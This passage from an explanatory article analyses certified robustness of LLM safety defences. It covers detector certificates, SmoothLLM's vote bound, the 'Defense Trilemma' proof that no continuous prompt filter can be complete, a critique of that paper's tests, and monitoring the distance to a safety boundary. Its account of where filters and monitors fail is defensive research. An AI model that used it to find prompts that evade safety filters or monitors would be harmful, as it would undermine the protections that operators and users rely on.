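A radius of two tokens is close to the most that these short prompts allow. Replacing the few words that express a harmful request makes it harmless, and an ideal detector should then stop flagging it. The researchers' annotations put this limit at an average of 2.12 substitutions. The gap between the certified radius and the limit was much wider for longer text. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the annotated limit rose to 14.6 substitutions, but the best certified average for a Llama-3-8B detector was 6.8.

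This certificate covers substitutions in prompts that the detector already flags. It does not cover arbitrary added text, harmful prompts that the detector misses, or the answers of the model it protects. Generated text is harder to certify than a yes-or-no verdict because one changed token affects all later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) addresses this problem, but for changes to the training data, not the prompt.

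SmoothLLM, a defence that sends several randomly altered copies of a prompt to the model, also relies on a vote. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its original certificate. If each copy independently produces a safe response with probability α, the chance that at least half of N copies do so is

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t)

summed over t from N/2, rounded up, to N. With N = 11 and α = 0.8, this is 98.8%. The certificate assumes that any hostile addition to a prompt stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this by allowing a small probability that the addition still works. That probability has to come from experiments on known attacks, and the tests covered only models with 7 billion parameters. A new kind of attack could therefore fall outside the certificate. *CluCERT* (2025) develops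 another smoothing method for language models and aims to reduce the cost of so many model calls.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that random sampling produces a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The upper bound comes from repeated runs, as in the calculations for refusals that vary between runs. The lower bound comes from searching for harmful answers and adding up their exact probabilities, each of which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. If the model writes one harmful answer with probability 0.001, the total risk is at least 0.001. The lower bound can prove that a rare failure exists even when thousands of ordinary runs have missed it, but a low value does not prove safety. The bounds also don't cover rewordings of the prompt.

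Exact proofs over all possible inputs exist only for small or simplified models. For such models, *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves that an edit has removed one skill and preserved others for every token sequence, even when the input vectors shift slightly. It also proves that no finite set of deterministic tests run from outside the model can certify the removal, because a model can pass every test and still use the skill on an untested input.

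### Why a continuous filter cannot be complete

Certificates describe one input and its neighbourhood. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, ask whether a filter could make every input safe. Their filter D rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. The score f(x) measures how harmful the model's response to prompt x is. A prompt is safe if f(x) is below τ, unsafe if it is above τ, and on the boundary if it equals τ. They consider three properties:

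- The filter is continuous, so similar prompts lead to similar rewritten prompts.
- It preserves utility, meaning that D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- It is complete, meaning that f(D(x)) is strictly below τ for every prompt.

They prove that no filter can have all three properties if f is continuous, both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and the space of prompts is connected. A space is connected if, however it is split into two non-empty parts, at least one part contains a point arbitrarily close to the other.

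We can prove this by splitting the space into the safe prompts and the rest. Because the space is connected, one part must contain a point z with points of the other arbitrarily close to it. If z were safe, its score would be strictly below τ, and by continuity all sufficiently close prompts would be safe too. So z is not safe, which means f(z) is at least τ. Since there are safe prompts arbitrarily close to z, f(z) is also a limit of scores below τ, so it is at most τ and therefore f(z) = τ.

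The filter is continuous and leaves the safe prompts near z unchanged, so it must also leave z unchanged. This gives f(D(z)) = τ, so the filter is not complete. The proof also requires that any two different points in the space have non-overlapping neighbourhoods, which is true wherever there is an ordinary distance. Bhatt and colleagues also checked the proof by computer in the language Lean.

This failure can be limited to a single prompt. Let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. Define D(x) = x up to 0.5 and D(x) = 1 − x above it. This filter is continuous, leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and turns 0.6 into 0.4 and 0.9 into 0.1. Only the prompt at exactly 0.5 stays at the threshold, and no prompt ends up above it. If responses at the threshold are harmless, this failure does no harm, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge.

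A small loss of utility removes even that point. If the filter starts at 0.49, with D(x) = max(0.98 − x, 0) above it, no output scores above 0.49, and the only safe prompts the filter changes are those between 0.49 and 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues prove that if a filter changes the scores of safe prompts by at most ε, some boundary prompt keeps a score of at least τ − ε. In the example, ε is 0.02 and the prompt at 0.5 ends at 0.48, which is exactly this limit.

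### When a whole region stays unsafe

A stronger result needs an assumption about steepness. Let K be the filter's Lipschitz constant and ℓ the largest amount by which it changes the score per unit of distance that it moves a prompt. Since D leaves the boundary prompt z in place, a prompt x at distance r from z ends up at most K · r from z. It has therefore moved at most (K + 1) · r, and its score has fallen by at most ℓ(K + 1) · r. If

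f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) · r

then x is still unsafe after filtering. Such prompts exist if the score rises from z in some direction at a rate G greater than ℓ(K + 1). By continuity, they fill a whole region.

For example, take G = 5, ℓ = 1 and K = 1. At a distance of 0.1 in the steep direction, the score is about 0.5 above the threshold, but the filter can lower it by at most 0.2.

Whether the condition G > ℓ(K + 1) holds depends on the direction in which the filter moves prompts. If it moves them down the steepest slope of the harm score, ℓ is as large as L, the score's Lipschitz constant, and G can never exceed ℓ(K + 1). In the example on the interval from 0 to 1, G, ℓ and K are all 1, so the condition fails because ℓ(K + 1) is 2. The theorem therefore applies to filters that move prompts mostly in directions where the harm score changes slowly.

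Bhatt and colleagues estimate G ≈ 5 and ℓ ≈ 1 for Llama-3-8B, using a hypothetical filter that replaces each unsafe prompt with the nearest safe one. These values are hard to reconcile. The shortest path to the safe region normally follows the steepest slope, so ℓ should be close to G for this filter. The condition would then fail.

### What the tests measured

A proved theorem needs no experimental confirmation, but experiments can show whether real prompts and filters meet its conditions. The tests by Bhatt and colleagues provide little evidence about that. They placed prompts on a 25 × 25 grid according to two properties of their wording and had GPT-4.1 score the responses. The largest test, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, filled 82 of the 625 cells, and 66 of those 82 were unsafe. The filters then changed a prompt's position on this grid, but none of them rewrote an actual prompt and sent it to the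 model.

In the main tests, the filter changed nothing, so ℓ is zero and the theorem predicts that every prompt with a score above τ will stay above τ. The predicted and observed sets were necessarily identical in all three tests, with 7, 7 and 66 cells, because both are the set of unsafe cells.

Another test used a filter that did move the cells. Bhatt and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to the scores and shifted each cell at 89.5 degrees to the downhill direction, almost along a line of equal harm. This made ℓ small enough to meet the steepness condition. The theorem predicted that 3 cells would stay unsafe. They did, and 65 others were also unsafe afterwards, which is unsurprising because shifts in that direction hardly lower the score. The filter also moved all 82 cells, including the 16 that were already safe, so it does not seem to have met the requirement to leave safe prompts unchanged.

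The tests to which the steepness theorem does not apply are more informative about filters. In these tests, the filter could move each unsafe cell a limited number of grid steps towards safety.

| Maximum number of steps | Cells still unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66 |
| 1 | 55 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 |

With enough reach, this simple filter left no unsafe cells. This does not contradict the theorem, because the filter jumps from one cell to another and so is not continuous.

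The grid was also too coarse to locate the proof's boundary prompt. The nearest cell's score was 0.375 away from the threshold of 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues expect this gap to vanish on a finer grid, which assumes that the score has no jumps. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tested three real filters on Llama-3-8B and found no violations of a related bound. However, the bound could hardly have been violated, because with their estimated constants it falls below zero, the lowest possible score, within less than one grid cell.

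### Prompts are discrete

One objection is that the proof does not apply to text prompts, because text changes by whole tokens and the space of prompts is therefore not connected. In a space of separate points, any filter is continuous.

Bhatt and colleagues first reply that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of scores. This is true, but the boundary point on that surface need not be a prompt. If the only prompts in the earlier example have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, there is no prompt at 0.5. A filter can then be complete by leaving the first two prompts unchanged and replacing each of the others with one of them.

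Their second reply is a separate theorem for finite sets of prompts. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. The proof takes an unsafe prompt u, which the filter turns into a safe prompt s. The filter leaves s unchanged, so u and s both become s.

Under the discrete theorem, complete filters are therefore possible, but they lose information. The model behind the filter cannot distinguish an ordinary request from a harmful one that the filter has rewritten, so a developer who wants to detect repeated misuse has to record prompts before filtering them. Such a filter is meant to replace harmful requests with harmless ones, and for many products the loss of information is a minor drawback.

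### Defences outside the theorem

Bhatt and colleagues limit their result to a single continuous filter that rewrites prompts. Many common defences work differently:

- A system that refuses a prompt above the threshold makes a sudden switch from answering to refusing, so it is not continuous.
- A check on the output can block a harmful answer whatever prompt led to it.
- Safety training changes the score f itself. If it removes all unsafe prompts, the theorem no longer applies. In the main grid of GPT-5 Mini, no score exceeded 0.50, so at that threshold there was no unsafe region.
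- A human reviewer or a second model can examine doubtful cases.

Adding randomness to the filter helps only in some cases. If the average score after filtering varies continuously with the prompt and equals the original score for safe prompts, some prompt on the boundary still has an average score equal to the threshold τ. This result does not apply to a filter whose probability of refusal jumps at the threshold.

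Measurement error is the practical difficulty for defences with a sharp cut-off. Suppose prompts are unsafe when f is 0.5 or more, and a classifier estimates f with an error of up to 0.05. To catch every unsafe prompt, it has to refuse whenever its estimate is 0.45 or more, so it may refuse safe prompts with true scores as low as 0.40. This trade-off exists whether or not the space of prompts is connected, and a more accurate classifier reduces it. In practice the error has no known upper limit, because a classifier can be badly wrong about an unfamiliar prompt.

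### Monitoring the distance to a boundary

Since their theorem rules out a complete filter of this kind, Bhatt and colleagues recommend monitoring how close a system is to the boundary while it runs. They propose using the margin certificate, by which a prompt with score f(x) is at least |f(x) − τ|/L from the boundary, where τ is the score at the boundary. L has to be a proved upper limit on the steepness of the score.

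They estimated L from the largest observed difference in score per unit of distance. An estimate from samples can only be too low, because a steeper place may lie between them, so the calculated safe distance tends to be too large. A small run on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 9 filled cells gave an L of 11.4, and the run with 82 cells gave 23.6. For a prompt with a score of 0.3, the higher value reduces the calculated safe distance from 0.017 to 0.008. A change in score of about 0.95, nearly its whole range, from one cell to the next would also give 23.6, so at that resolution the score gives almost no warning of the boundary.

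A known failure sets an upper bound on the distance from a prompt to the safety boundary. If a tester gets a harmful output by making three edits to the prompt, the boundary is at most three edits away. Searching harder can lower this upper bound, and a better certificate raises the lower bound. While the two bounds are far apart, the monitor cannot determine the distance.

The distance must also measure something that users can change. A position on a grid of two wording properties leaves out everything else about a prompt, so two prompts in the same cell can have very different scores. Token edits are easy to count, but a single edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and twenty can leave it unchanged. Because models sample their answers at random, the monitor needs an average over several answers or a reliable way to predict that average.

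Any guarantee for the monitor itself holds only under the conditions of its test. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) provides guarantees for models that judge other models' outputs. Each guarantee applies to a particular generating model, system prompt, set of sampling settings and distribution of prompts. If any of these changes, a developer has to recompute the guarantee on newly labelled examples. Users also change the distribution of prompts when they learn what the monitor catches and adapt their prompts.
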